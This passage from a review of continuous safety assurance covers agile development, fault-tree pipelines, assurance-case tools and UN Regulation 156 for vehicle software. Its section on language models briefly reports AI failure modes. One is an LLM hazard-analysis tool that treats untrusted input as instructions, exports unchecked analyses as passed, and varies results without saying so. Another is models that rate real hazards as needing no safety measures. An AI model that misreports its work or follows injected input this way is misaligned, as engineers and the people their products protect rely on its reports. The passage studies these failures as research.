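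The study cannot show whether S-Scrum makes products safer than Scrum does, because the researchers collected no safety data during the five sprints of ordinary Scrum. The first author was also both product owner and safety expert in sprints 6 and 7. The study is more useful as an account of what goes wrong when a team tries to analyse hazards every three weeks. A Scrum Master and a product owner from the German company EPLAN recognised part of this account. Their teams already discussed technical questions with experts before planning a sprint and refined requirements one sprint ahead. They thought making a team member the resident expert would be harder, because the company would have to consider training, responsibility and the person's career.

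### From unsafe control action to automated test

The format the students used for their completion criteria comes from behaviour-driven development, in which people describe what a system should do in short scenarios that a computer can run as tests. Each scenario has a context (Given), an event (When) and an outcome (Then).

Wang and Wagner illustrate the route from STPA to such a test with a car that parks itself. The safety analyst has identified an unsafe control action: during auto-parking, the car does not stop immediately when there is an obstacle in front of it. The analyst also notes what information the decision to stop depends on, in this case the forward distance measured by an ultrasonic sensor. The analyst, a developer and a business analyst then hold a "3 Amigos Meeting" and turn the unsafe action into a scenario:

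- Given that the car is parking itself,
- When the ultrasonic sensor reports a forward distance at or below the threshold,
- Then the car stops immediately.

The developer writes code for each line of the scenario to set up the situation, supply the short distance and check whether the software orders a stop. If the test fails, the team has found an unsafe scenario and has to correct the code. Once the test passes, a delivery pipeline can rerun it after every change, and the wording still shows which safety requirement it belongs to. This is the main attraction for continuous assurance, since the test is also a trace link. But the test does not check the threshold or the sensor reading. If the threshold leaves too little room to stop, or the sensor misses a thin post, the test will still pass. The team can add scenarios only for the cases it thinks of.

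### The experiment with 44 students

Wang and Wagner compared behaviour-driven tests with ordinary user acceptance testing, in which participants wrote acceptance criteria as plain text and checked the code by hand. The 44 participants were bachelor's students on a software engineering course, and each received about an hour of individual training. The researchers divided them into four groups according to their Java experience. Two groups used each method, one working on a Lego vehicle that parks itself and the other on one that stops and starts at a crossroads.

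The experiment had three sessions of 30 minutes. The students first received a list of 30 unsafe control actions and wrote scenarios or criteria for them. In the second session they tested Java code in which the researchers had planted faults. In the third, each student spent 15 minutes explaining the tests as a developer and 15 minutes questioning another student's tests as a business analyst, and then rated the communication on a scale from -2 to +2. The group averages were as follows:

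| Measure | System 1, behaviour-driven | System 1, acceptance | System 2, behaviour-driven | System 2, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stories tested per minute | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Line coverage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fault detection | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Communication | 1.27 | -0.05 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Productivity, line coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) and fault detection showed no statistically significant difference. Wang and Wagner had expected automated tests to be more productive. In their video recordings, students using the behaviour-driven tool spent a quarter to a half of their time on its naming rules and file hierarchy, which may explain why the automated tests were not more productive. Wang and Wagner also suspect that they had simplified the code so much that students could find the planted faults just by reading it.

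With 11 students in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The differences in line coverage narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.057 and 0.051), with medium effect sizes in favour of behaviour-driven tests. The two results come from different students, and pooling their p-values by Fisher's method gives about 0.02. However, the researchers used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass, so this result justifies little more than repeating the experiment with more people. The fault detection scores are harder to interpret because individual scores in the paper reach 2.17, while such a score is normally the share of planted faults that the tests catch, which cannot exceed 1.

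The methods differed clearly only in communication, with p below 0.00001 for both systems. The paper gives an effect size of 2.9 for the first system, but its means and standard deviations imply about 1.3, which is still large. However, the students rated the communication themselves and knew which method they had used. Some of their answers also credited behaviour-driven tests with exposing gaps before development and reducing the time spent on acceptance tests at the end of a sprint, although the code already existed when they wrote their tests and the experiment had no sprints. They may have been rating the method as they had learned it in the course.

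The assignment to groups was not random. The behaviour-driven groups had median acceptance-testing experience of 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3 in both other groups. Wang and Wagner found no significant difference in background, but with groups this small, even a real difference would rarely be significant. Students also played the business analysts, so we cannot tell from the ratings how well an experienced analyst would have understood the tests.

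The experiment tested a format for writing tests, not STPA itself, because every group started with unsafe control actions that had already been identified. The researchers also removed the accidents, hazards and system-level requirements from the STPA report, after the full version proved too complicated in a pilot with six master's students. A real team would have to produce and understand the removed parts as well.

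Wang, Degutis and Wagner (2018), in *Speed up BDD for safety verification in agile development*, addressed the lost time with a semi-automated tool. They gave it to 11 more students and compared the results with those of 22 students from the first experiment. With the tool, productivity was more than seven times as high, line coverage more than 1.5 times as high and fault detection more than twice as high. The productivity gain is too large to dismiss, and it fits the video evidence about naming rules. But the two groups of students took part at different times. The researchers also measured the benefit of the tool, so the results don't show whether behaviour-driven tests find more safety problems than a careful manual check.

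### Two aerospace projects

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two similar projects by professional developers, one using an adapted form of Scrum and the other using waterfall. The Scrum project had to meet DO-178C at Level A, the strictest level. It had independent teams for testing and documentation, staff who kept in touch with the certification authority, and separate acceptance criteria for function and compliance.

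The Scrum project needed 76% less effort per requirement, fixed defects 78% faster and had less than half the defect density. The comparison included only one project on each side, so differences in the people, the product or the organisation's experience could account for much of this. Defect density also depends on how hard people look for defects, and a defect may have nothing to do with safety. Verification and validation took more effort under Scrum because the team repeated activities in every sprint and often restructured its code. This extra work matters at least as much as the savings, since a company that wanted to certify the output of every sprint would have to repeat even more activities.

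### What the reviews count

Literature reviews show that such comparisons are unusual. The 2010 review by Cawley, Wang and Richardson, cited by Fitzgerald and colleagues, found only four empirical studies, two of which covered embedded software but not regulated settings. Kasauli and colleagues began their 2018 review with 1,986 search results from a single database and ended with 34 papers. The benefits they collected include lower costs, better test cases and a stronger safety culture. Most are claims by people who had tried or proposed a method, and the selection rules admitted technical proposals and studies with students. The papers from 2006 to 2010 were very positive, while later ones discussed difficulties more.

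*A Systematic Literature Review on Application of Agile Software Development Process Models* (Maqsood, Choma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review. It covers 72 studies, but none from after 2020. They include 21 example applications, 16 case studies, 13 literature reviews, ten surveys or interview studies, eight experience reports, two experiments, one field study and one action research study.

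How many of these are empirical depends on which categories are counted. Case studies, surveys, experiments, the field study and the action research add up to 30, or 42%. Adding experience reports raises the share to 53%, and adding example applications raises it to 82%. The categories are also unreliable. Maqsood and colleagues list the QUMAS case study as an example application. The 2012 comparison of SafeScrum with IEC 61508 was a desk exercise, but they list it as a survey or interview study. Their one field study is the Stuttgart students' Smart Home, and they omit the experiment with 44 students.

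The quality of the studies is also a problem. Two of the reviewers scored ten randomly chosen papers for rigour, to check that their judgements agreed. Each paper could earn up to one point each for describing the context, describing the study design and discussing threats to validity. The average was 1.4 out of 3, and eight of the ten papers scored zero for discussing threats to validity. Maqsood and colleagues nevertheless report "promising results" on time, cost and quality. They acknowledge that the studies are mainly experiments or pilot projects, and that the conclusions may not apply to large industrial projects.

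There is even less research on DevOps and safety. Nouri and colleagues searched for an earlier systematic review of the safety of DevOps before starting their own, published in 2025, and found none. They sorted the problems in the automotive literature into 11 clusters and matched them with proposed solutions. This helps people design a process but does not show that the solutions work. *When Continuous Delivery Is Not an Option* (2025) also calls the literature on continuous software engineering in complex and regulated fields scarce.

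Surveys of practitioners could show what companies do, but they age quickly. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected between April and June 2019. Of 129 respondents, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or with model-based software engineering and went on to the main questions. These included which lifecycle model a project had followed, whether the system had gone through certification and what bugs it had. The researchers are now repeating the survey.

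The research questions in the three reviews by Kasauli, Maqsood and Nouri and their colleagues concern methods, benefits, difficulties and proposed solutions, not whether products developed with agile methods injure fewer people. The studies with measurements used hazards identified, planted faults caught and defects per unit of code as substitutes for injuries. A practical reason is that serious accidents are rare, so researchers would have to follow many similar products for years to see a difference, or use a more common event, such as a recall.

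## Prototypes that produce safety evidence in the delivery pipeline

A delivery pipeline can rerun automated tests after every change, but it cannot update fault trees and safety cases that experts maintain by hand. Researchers and engineers at Siemens, Honeywell, Volvo Cars and elsewhere have designed ways to bring this work into the pipeline. Their prototypes collect evidence well and can flag evidence that a change has made outdated, but deciding whether the evidence is sufficient has been much harder to automate.

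### From system model to safety case

Zeller's 2021 design covers every step from the system model to the assessor. He wanted engineers to replace documents with models, because a program cannot easily determine which component a paragraph in a spreadsheet concerns. A model element can link to the requirement it fulfils and to the analyses and tests that cover it.

The pipeline starts after the hazard analysis. He assumed that people had already done this analysis by hand, set the safety goals and broken them down into requirements. He thought software might eventually find hazards by simulating a system with its surroundings (for a car, the driver, roads and traffic) and recording which failures lead to harm, but he left this out of the pipeline.

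Engineers first model the architecture, including hardware, software and the connections between them, and assign each safety requirement to an element of the model. They also model how the software behaves, for instance in Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control software by connecting blocks.

The pipeline generates component fault trees from this model. An ordinary fault tree covers the whole system, so a change to one part can mean redrawing much of it. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, with input ports for failures that arrive from other components and output ports for failures it passes on. The classifier in SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, would have an output called "pedestrian missed", which would occur if the camera sent a blank image or if the neural network misclassified a good one. A program then connects the ports according to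 the architecture to form a tree for the whole system. For hardware, this requires a library with a small tree for every part, down to the resistors. When an engineer changes the model, the pipeline rebuilds the tree.

A program can also generate tests from the tree, which records how failures spread and which ones the system should withstand. Each test provokes a particular failure and checks the response. The pipeline provokes failures with data probes, small programmable components that read or alter variables while the system runs. One probe can feed a component a wrong value, or a correct one too late, while another monitors the output. The tests run in a simulation or on the real hardware.

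The last product is the safety case. People write its basic structure, deriving its claims from the safety requirements and regulations, and revise it only when those requirements change. The pipeline attaches new analyses and test results to the claims they support. It stores the argument and evidence together in a machine-readable format called a Digital Dependability Identity, so a program can look for claims without evidence and trace which claims a change affects.

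An independent assessor then reviews the result. The pipeline can generate the technical documents for this review, and Zeller suggests that assessors follow the project throughout so they can reserve time for each release. This should shorten the wait, but the assessor still reviews every release.

Loba and colleagues criticise this design, among others, for leaving the safety argument until the last step before certification. The criticism is only partly fair, because the claims come from requirements that people wrote before the pipeline ran. Zeller himself raises a more awkward problem: safety standards require a company to qualify any tool whose results nobody reviews, which means showing that the tool can be trusted. The company therefore has to qualify more tools as the pipeline replaces more of the reviewing. Qualification requirements differ between industries, companies and even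 projects, and Zeller knew of no general solution.

The paper describes a design but does not report a trial in which a team used the whole pipeline for a release, so it has no figures on time saved or on how often the generated trees are wrong.

### A fault tree before and after an update

Suppose a brake controller has two redundant channels, either of which can stop the car. Each channel fails with probability 0.001 over some fixed period. The car loses its brakes only if both fail, and if the failures are independent, the probability is

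0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

An update then routes the sensor data for both channels through one new gateway, which fails with probability 0.0001. The gateway is ten times as reliable as either channel, so an engineer who reviews it by itself may see no problem. But the car now loses its brakes if the gateway fails or if both channels fail:

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101.

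Brake failure has become about 101 times as likely, and the gateway accounts for 99% of it.

A regenerated fault tree shows this. The gateway connects to both channels in the system model, so the program adds it as a single event that can disable the brakes. If the company had set a limit of 0.00001, the old version would have passed at a tenth of the limit, and the new one would fail at ten times the limit. The pipeline can block the release and report the gateway as the reason, and the engineers can then add a second gateway.

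The result depends on how the model represents the gateway. If an engineer mistakenly gives each channel its own copy, the calculated probability of failure is 0.0011 for each channel and about 0.0000012 for both together. This looks like a slight increase and stays within the limit, but the true probability of losing both is more than 80 times higher.

If the engineer leaves the gateway out of the model, the regenerated tree is identical to the old one, so the pipeline reports one in a million again and passes the release. The generated tests don't catch the omission because they come from the same tree and never switch off the gateway. Generating the code from the model gives some protection, since software missing from the model would then be missing from the product too. But it doesn't protect against failures in things the channels share outside the model, such as a power supply or a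 connector that lets in water. The channels may also share code. If an update installs the same bug in both, their failures are no longer independent, and engineers cannot multiply the two probabilities.

A fault tree also covers only the dangerous event at its top. A tree for "the brakes fail" does not cover ghost braking, which is braking for no reason. Ghost braking is more dangerous at motorway speed, so an update that lets SMIRK brake at that speed may make the car less safe without changing the probabilities in this tree. Someone has to revisit the hazard analysis, which Zeller's pipeline takes as given.

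### Safety cases in modules

In incremental certification, an assessor examines only what a change affects and reuses earlier evidence for the rest, so the company needs a reason to believe that this evidence is still valid. To provide that reason, Borg, Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases*, proposed dividing the assurance case, a safety case that may also cover other qualities such as security, into modules. Their process is meant for companies that sell many variants of a product and update them often. Engineers build the product from components, each with its own contract and module of the assurance case. Developers update the case as the product changes, and assessors examine it repeatedly instead of once at the end. Two years later, Zeller found the proposed methods and tools "very abstract and immature".

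A contract in this sense states what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. SMIRK's radar might guarantee a distance reading no more than 50 milliseconds old, assuming that other features use at most half the capacity of the data connection. The radar's module of the safety case shows that the guarantee holds under that assumption. The brake's module relies on the guarantee without repeating the argument.

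Now suppose another team updates lane keeping. If the new version stays within its share of the connection, the arguments for the radar and the brake still hold, and the assessor can concentrate on lane keeping. If it exceeds its share, the radar's assumption fails, and the assessor has to reopen both modules. This check could catch the delayed radar reading that worries engineers about feature-by-feature development, but only if the contract covered delay. If it covered only the accuracy of the reading, the same update would pass. Engineers therefore have to think about the whole system when they write the contracts, but they then have less work at each later release.

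McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, report that assurance cases for complex systems easily become too difficult to develop and maintain. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, they present an approach that lets specialists write modules together without learning the theory of contracts, which few safety experts know. The approach also allows for concerns that affect each other. For example, encrypting the radar's messages would improve security but might delay the readings.

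Car makers were still working towards such modules in 2025. Sivencrona (2025), a senior technical leader at Volvo Cars, outlines the company's approach in *Safe Continuous Deployment (CD) in the Automotive Industry*. Suppliers often develop a component before they know which car it will go into, so they state their assumptions about the car and supply a fragment of safety case based on them. Volvo's engineers must then show, for every release, that the car meets these assumptions. The pipeline puts the fragments together, and developers must meet extra conditions before merging a change.

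He also wants engineers to plan the evidence for each release several releases ahead, because some of it takes a long time to gather. Cars on the road could supply part of it. When the software classifies a space as free of pedestrians, the car could compare this with what its sensors detect there a moment later and record any conflict. Engineers would then have evidence for the next version's safety case without waiting for accidents.

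He lists many remaining challenges, including tracing dependencies between components, replacing sensors, changing the architecture and producing correct safety documentation. Open-source software is another challenge, because the Linux kernel changes so quickly that it is hard to keep a safety case up to date with it. Cassel and colleagues similarly aim to test only the components a change affects, and they also describe this as future research.

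### ARCOS, RACK and CLARISSA

DARPA, the research agency of the American military, made the largest attempt to automate certification in its Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) programme. According to DARPA's *ARCOS*, certification could not keep up with the amount of software for two reasons. People had to evaluate so much evidence that their reviews could be superficial, incomplete or very slow. They also had no sound way to divide an evaluation into parts, so they evaluated the same component again in every system that used it. ARCOS therefore set out to automate the evaluation of evidence as well as its production, which is more than Zeller attempted.

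GE Research (2022), which led a $10.5 million project in the programme, estimated that recertifying modest code changes can take up to a year and cost up to $5 million. In Nextgov's *Software Certification Could Get A Little Simpler Under Evolving DARPA Project* (2022), GE's Kit Siu described the best outcome as engineers arriving at a test site in the morning, changing the software in response to the previous day's flight, and having approval to fly by lunchtime.

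The project's main product was the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit, or RACK. Evidence for an aircraft is scattered over requirements tools, code repositories, modelling software and build systems, often at several companies. Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* describes how RACK brings this evidence together in a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the relations between them. Rules define which items and relations are allowed, so RACK can detect records that break them. An engineer could, for example, query it for requirements that have no passing test for the current build. GE's partners also worked on recording where each item came from, who had handled it and when it changed. RACK links certification evidence in roughly the way that the connected tools at QUMAS linked tasks and code.

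CLARISSA, another ARCOS project, deals with the argument. *CLARISSA*, a 2023 paper by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues at Honeywell, SRI International and elsewhere, describes the argument's basic unit, the "theory", which is a reusable template for part of an argument. One theory is about static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. It contains the claim that a certain tool has shown certain code to have a certain property, and lists the evidence the user must supply. A regulator could approve the template once and afterwards check only whether developers had applied it properly. Assessors could then reuse earlier judgements, as incremental certification requires.

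A theory also comes with known defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. Developers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The researchers tried this on part of ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot, for a drone on surveillance flights within a fixed boundary. Most of the defeaters they recorded concerned weak justifications or missing evidence.

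CLARISSA's software translates the safety case into a logic program and searches it for unsupported claims, unanswered defeaters and misapplied templates. These checks help establish that the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusions follow from its premises. A sound argument also needs true premises, and the software does not check whether they are true. Human evaluators must attest that the evidence is strong enough, that each step is justified and that the remaining risk is negligible.

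The tools do help them weigh the evidence. One measure compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose an assessor is already 95% confident that a brake detects pedestrians reliably, and the brake then passes a test that an unreliable brake would pass just as often. The assessor is still 95% confident, but the test added nothing to that confidence, so the measure is log 1 = 0. If a reliable brake would pass 99% of the time and an unreliable one only 10%, a pass would raise the assessor's confidence to about 99.5%.

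In another calculation, the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it, so a safety case resting on 34 claims, each with 1% doubt, has 34% doubt at the top. This rule is cautious, and it is useful because a reviewer looking at 34 claims marked green could easily conclude that all is well. But the probabilities are people's estimates, and the calculation cannot correct for an assessor who is too confident in a test.

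In 2024, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues connected CLARISSA to a delivery pipeline. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* describes a demonstration in which a developer's change makes the code depend on a version of the logging library log4j that has a known security hole. A program called the Evidential Tool Bus detects the changed files and reruns the analyses that depend on them. One analysis shows that the code no longer has a certain property. RACK stores the new evidence, and CLARISSA generates a defeater and attaches it to the claim that relied on the property, turning the claim red.

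Ordinary security scanners also find vulnerable libraries, but an engineer then has to work out by hand which claim each finding undermines. The demonstration automates that link. This is the easier case for automation, because a failed check is enough to put a claim in doubt, whereas restoring the claim requires someone to judge that the repair is adequate and that nothing else has gone wrong.

Similar prototypes divide the work in much the same way. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) accept that people have to write the argument patterns by hand and focus on the laborious job of filling them in for a particular system. In *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases*, Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues use an underwater vehicle that has to return home before its battery runs out.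 Their software follows links from a changed requirement, through the design and tests, to the claims it affects. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama (2025) uses a robot that inspects nuclear sites. All three are demonstrations on example systems.

### Has any of this shortened certification?

None of these accounts of ARCOS reports a measured saving in certification time. GE's figures of a year and $5 million are for the old process, and approval by lunchtime was a hope. The log4j demonstration shows that the tools work together, but the researchers did not time it against engineers doing the same update by hand.

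Lockheed Martin's pilot projects come closest to a result. They use ArcCert, an ARCOS-funded tool suite, and include certification under DO-178, the aircraft software standard. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* (Castillo-Effen and Traub, 2026) describes how ArcCert runs alongside the company's pipelines, takes in evidence largely automatically and builds the assurance case as development proceeds. Users report that preparing for certification takes less time and effort. Traub has been authorised for 25 years to approve software on behalf of the American aviation regulator and has led about 100 reviews and audits, so he knows what assessors ask for. Still, both speakers work for the company introducing the tool, and their summary gives no figures. The reported saving is also in the developers' preparation, so it does not show that the authorities decide any faster.

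Anyone who wants to measure this can still get the tools from a public site, which also hosts the programme's data and lessons, according to Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*. Another DARPA programme may produce figures for related tools. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months, on military systems already in service, that will assess the cost, time and expertise needed to adopt formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software.

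### Choosing which tests to run

Over-the-air updates multiply the versions that a car maker has to test. If drivers can accept or decline each of ten updates, there are 1,024 possible combinations, before counting different models and regional variants. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, including engineers from General Motors, developed CRISP, a method for deciding which tests to run first and which to leave out (*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, 2026). As an example of what can go wrong, they cite a Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power.

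CRISP prioritises tests by the safety margin each one had before the update. One requirement in the experiment is that the car stays at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front. A test in which the gap shrank to 21 metres was a near miss, while one in which it never fell below 60 metres had a wide margin. After an update, CRISP runs the near misses first, since a small change in behaviour is most likely to turn those into failures. Engineers can also set a threshold and skip tests with larger margins, or test only one of several cars that behave alike.

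The researchers simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in seven vehicles and 22 driving scenarios, 12 of them copied from real roads. The 224 tests took 59 hours to run, and the software passed them all before the updates. Over five updates, selecting which tests to rerun saved up to about 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8% of the tests that would have revealed a failure. For some updates, it found 95.6% and saved up to about four hours.

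On average, the selection missed about one failing test in five. Several tests may reveal the same fault, so the share of missed faults could be smaller, but this is still a lot to miss in order to save 3.3 hours. A company could save more time by running the simulations on several computers at once. The ordering is a better option, because developers hear about most failures sooner, and it misses no failing tests if the company runs all the tests before release. CRISP outperformed both a random order and an established method at finding the failing tests.

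Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when an update makes modest changes, so that tests with small margins before the update are still the critical ones afterwards. When an update causes problems somewhere unexpected, the critical tests are no longer the ones that had small margins. Safety engineers most need the complete set of tests for this kind of update.

### Language models and the judgements that remain

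Language models are an obvious tool to try for the manual hazard analysis at the start of the pipeline. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine of them on cases from real car projects, which certified safety engineers had originally analysed in workshops. The benchmark contains 3,000 cases, 1,000 of them for testing. All 3,000 concern the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force, but they vary in manoeuvre, road, weather, speed and people nearby.

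A model first describes what could happen and who is at risk, then rates the hazard's frequency, severity and controllability. A table in ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, maps these ratings to an integrity level or to "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

The best macro-F1 score for the integrity level was 0.261, where 1 would be perfect. Macro-F1 gives every level equal weight, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one. The highest accuracy was 53%. Models found it especially hard to judge how well a driver could control the situation, with a best macro-F1 of 0.216. The two engineers who checked each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

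The direction of the errors matters more than their number, because a rating that is too strict wastes effort while one that is too lax removes protection. Pooled over the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that needed an integrity level were rated QM. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. For level C, the strictest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. In a pipeline like Zeller's, a hazard wrongly rated QM would have no safety goal, and therefore no requirement, fault tree, generated test or claim in the safety case, so every later check could still pass.

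Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to rating risk on their own. The models' scores support only part of this conclusion. The models usually identified the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to harm was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model did this scoring, though its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. GPT-5.5 performed best on risk ratings, and newer models may do better. Some errors may also have occurred because three worked examples were not enough to convey the companies' conventions.

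Frequent releases also make consistency a problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, a form of hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions. Its developers also analysed the tool itself this way. The hazards they found include inventing or misapplying a safety standard, treating untrusted input as an instruction, exporting an unchecked analysis as if it had passed, and giving different results from one run to the next without telling the user. The last is particularly troublesome for continuous assurance, because if two analyses of the same software identify different hazards, an engineer who finds a new hazard after an update cannot tell whether the update caused it.

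Researchers are also trying language models as reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers the automatic review of assurance cases, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers checking the quality of the objections, or defeaters, that models raise. A model that suggests defeaters can be useful even if many are wrong, because a person can dismiss the bad ones. If a model approves safety cases, the most important measure is how often it accepts a flawed argument. To measure this, researchers would need safety cases with known flaws, including flaws that the text doesn't reveal, such as the gateway that nobody modelled.

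CLARISSA uses language models for the more modest task of identifying the object, property and conditions in a claim written in ordinary English, so that the logic program can process it. The person who wrote the claim can see at once whether the model identified them correctly. A company that used a model to decide whether the evidence was sufficient would have no such quick check, and it would have to qualify the model as a safety tool if nobody reviewed the decisions.

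## Rules and certificates that cover the update process

Even with automated evidence, a release has to wait if an assessor must approve every version. Regulators can shorten this wait by approving the process a company uses to make, check and install its updates. The company can then release most updates without separate approval, and the assessor examines whether its process would catch a dangerous one.

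In countries with type approval, a regulator must approve a vehicle design before the maker may sell cars of that type. The regulator tests a few examples and relies on the factory to build the rest the same way, so it also checks the factory's arrangements for doing this. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) extended these arrangements to software, because an update to one system can affect other approved systems.

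UN Regulation 156 is part of EU type approval. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), and covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. *UN Regulation No. 156*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, listed 61 parties to it in April 2026. Since July 2026, EU countries have had to refuse to register new complete vehicles that don't comply. Vehicles that several companies build in stages have until July 2029.

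### What the assessor checks

Under UN Regulation 156, a vehicle maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it follows for every update, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. The legal text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires the maker to describe its procedures, sign a declaration that it has them in place and will maintain them, and demonstrate them to the approval authority. The British authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, audits the management system and interviews the people involved. Its *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes this approach as very different from conventional regulation.

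The certificate is valid for at most three years. The certificate template has spaces for the maker's name and address, the date and report number of the audit, and an expiry date, but none for a vehicle or a software version.

For every update, the maker must have a way to:

- identify each software version and the hardware it runs on, with a checksum or similar data that reveals altered files;
- find other systems that depend on the one it is updating;
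- determine whether the update affects a type-approved system, or adds or enables a function that was absent when the authority approved the car;
- determine whether it affects any other system the car needs to operate safely;
- identify the cars that should receive it and confirm that it suits their last known hardware and software.

Most of this is impact analysis, which safety standards already require. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, so a maker could use spreadsheets or the regenerated fault trees that Zeller designed at Siemens. The authority has to judge whether the maker's processes for testing software are "appropriate".

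Before approving a vehicle type, the authority or a testing organisation also tests a sample of the documented measures on an actual vehicle. For example, a tester might interrupt an update to see whether the car recovers.

This arrangement can greatly reduce the authority's work. Suppose a maker releases an update every two weeks, or 78 in three years, and six of them affect type approvals. An authority that approved every version would make 78 decisions. Under UN Regulation 156, the authority audits the maker once and handles six applications. The other 72 updates still need evidence, but the maker both produces and judges it.

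For each update, UN Regulation 156 requires the vehicle maker to record that the software passed verification and validation and that the installation will be safe and secure. This evidence doesn't have to include a safety case. According to *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021), the regulation is meant to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval. This is narrower than continuous assurance, and a maker that follows ISO 26262 still has to keep the safety case valid itself.

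### A steering update and an infotainment update

Inspectors need a simple way to tell whether a car is running approved software. Many control units may contribute to one approved function, so UN Regulation 156 provides for a single identifier, the RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number), in which X is the number of a UN regulation. The identifier for steering, which comes under UN Regulation 79, is the R79SWIN. The maker keeps a register of the software versions and checksums that belong to each identifier. Anyone with the right equipment can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic port. A maker that doesn't store the identifier on the car must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

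Zastrow, who worked at the car maker Stellantis and chaired a technical committee of the industry association OICA, used steering as his worked example. The car starts with R79SWIN 0023 and a steering approval numbered 00322, extension 00. The maker wants to let the car steer itself within its lane at higher speeds. Its engineers find that the update changes a value in the approval documents and that the earlier tests don't cover the new speeds, so the maker has to apply to extend the steering approval before it releases the update.

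The application lists the new software as R79SWIN 0024. If the authority is satisfied, it issues extension 01 of the same approval. The maker also notifies the approval authorities that cars already on the road may receive version 0024. Owners can then install the update, and the registration certificate changes if necessary. At the car's next periodic inspection, an inspector can read the identifier and check whether it is authorised.

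Zastrow's slides don't give the time an extension takes. This is the most important missing figure for a company that wants to release steering updates every month, because those updates still have to wait for the authority.

The identifier changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If engineers fix a steering bug without affecting the approval, the car keeps R79SWIN 0023, and the maker enters the new software version and its checksum in the register.

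Suppose the same maker adds a podcast app to the infotainment system. Its engineers check which other systems depend on the infotainment computer and conclude that the app doesn't affect any approved function. They record the app's purpose, the systems it may affect, the reasons for not seeking approval, the conditions for installing it and the fact that it passed its tests. The maker checks that the app is compatible with the target cars and tells owners what will change. It doesn't need to apply to the authority, and every RXSWIN stays the same.

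The podcast app is an easy case only if the infotainment system is separate from the car's other systems. EU type approval also covers the speedometer, reversing detection, and the marking of controls and warning lights. In a car that shows all of these on one central screen, an app that overloads the computer could freeze the speedometer. The delayed radar reading discussed earlier raises the same problem. UN Regulation 156 requires the maker to look for such dependencies, but a poor analysis can miss one, and the maker will then probably conclude that the update doesn't need approval.

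### When an installation fails

An over-the-air update, which the maker sends to a car over a wireless network, can stop halfway because the battery runs low or the connection fails. UN Regulation 156 requires that the car can then either return to its previous software version (a rollback) or enter a safe state. Zastrow's summary mentions only the rollback. The regulation defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. A parked car that won't start would presumably qualify, so a car could meet the requirement and still leave its owner unable to drive after a failed update.

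The car may begin an installation only if it has enough power to finish, including for a possible recovery. If installing the software while driving could be dangerous, the maker must show how it will prevent the car from being driven during the installation. Updates that require skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor afterwards, may go ahead only if a qualified person is present or in control of the process. The owner must be able to find out beforehand what the update is for, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

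These requirements apply to failed installations. If new steering software installs correctly but steers badly, the rule on restoring the previous version doesn't apply. The maker can send a correction or reissue the old version, but someone first has to notice the problem.

### The 2026 amendments and ISO 24089

Zastrow pointed out a legal gap in 2021. Type-approval law governs new designs, while registration law governs cars that people already own, and manufacturers wanted to send those cars updates that affect approvals too. He called for countries to harmonise their laws to allow such updates.

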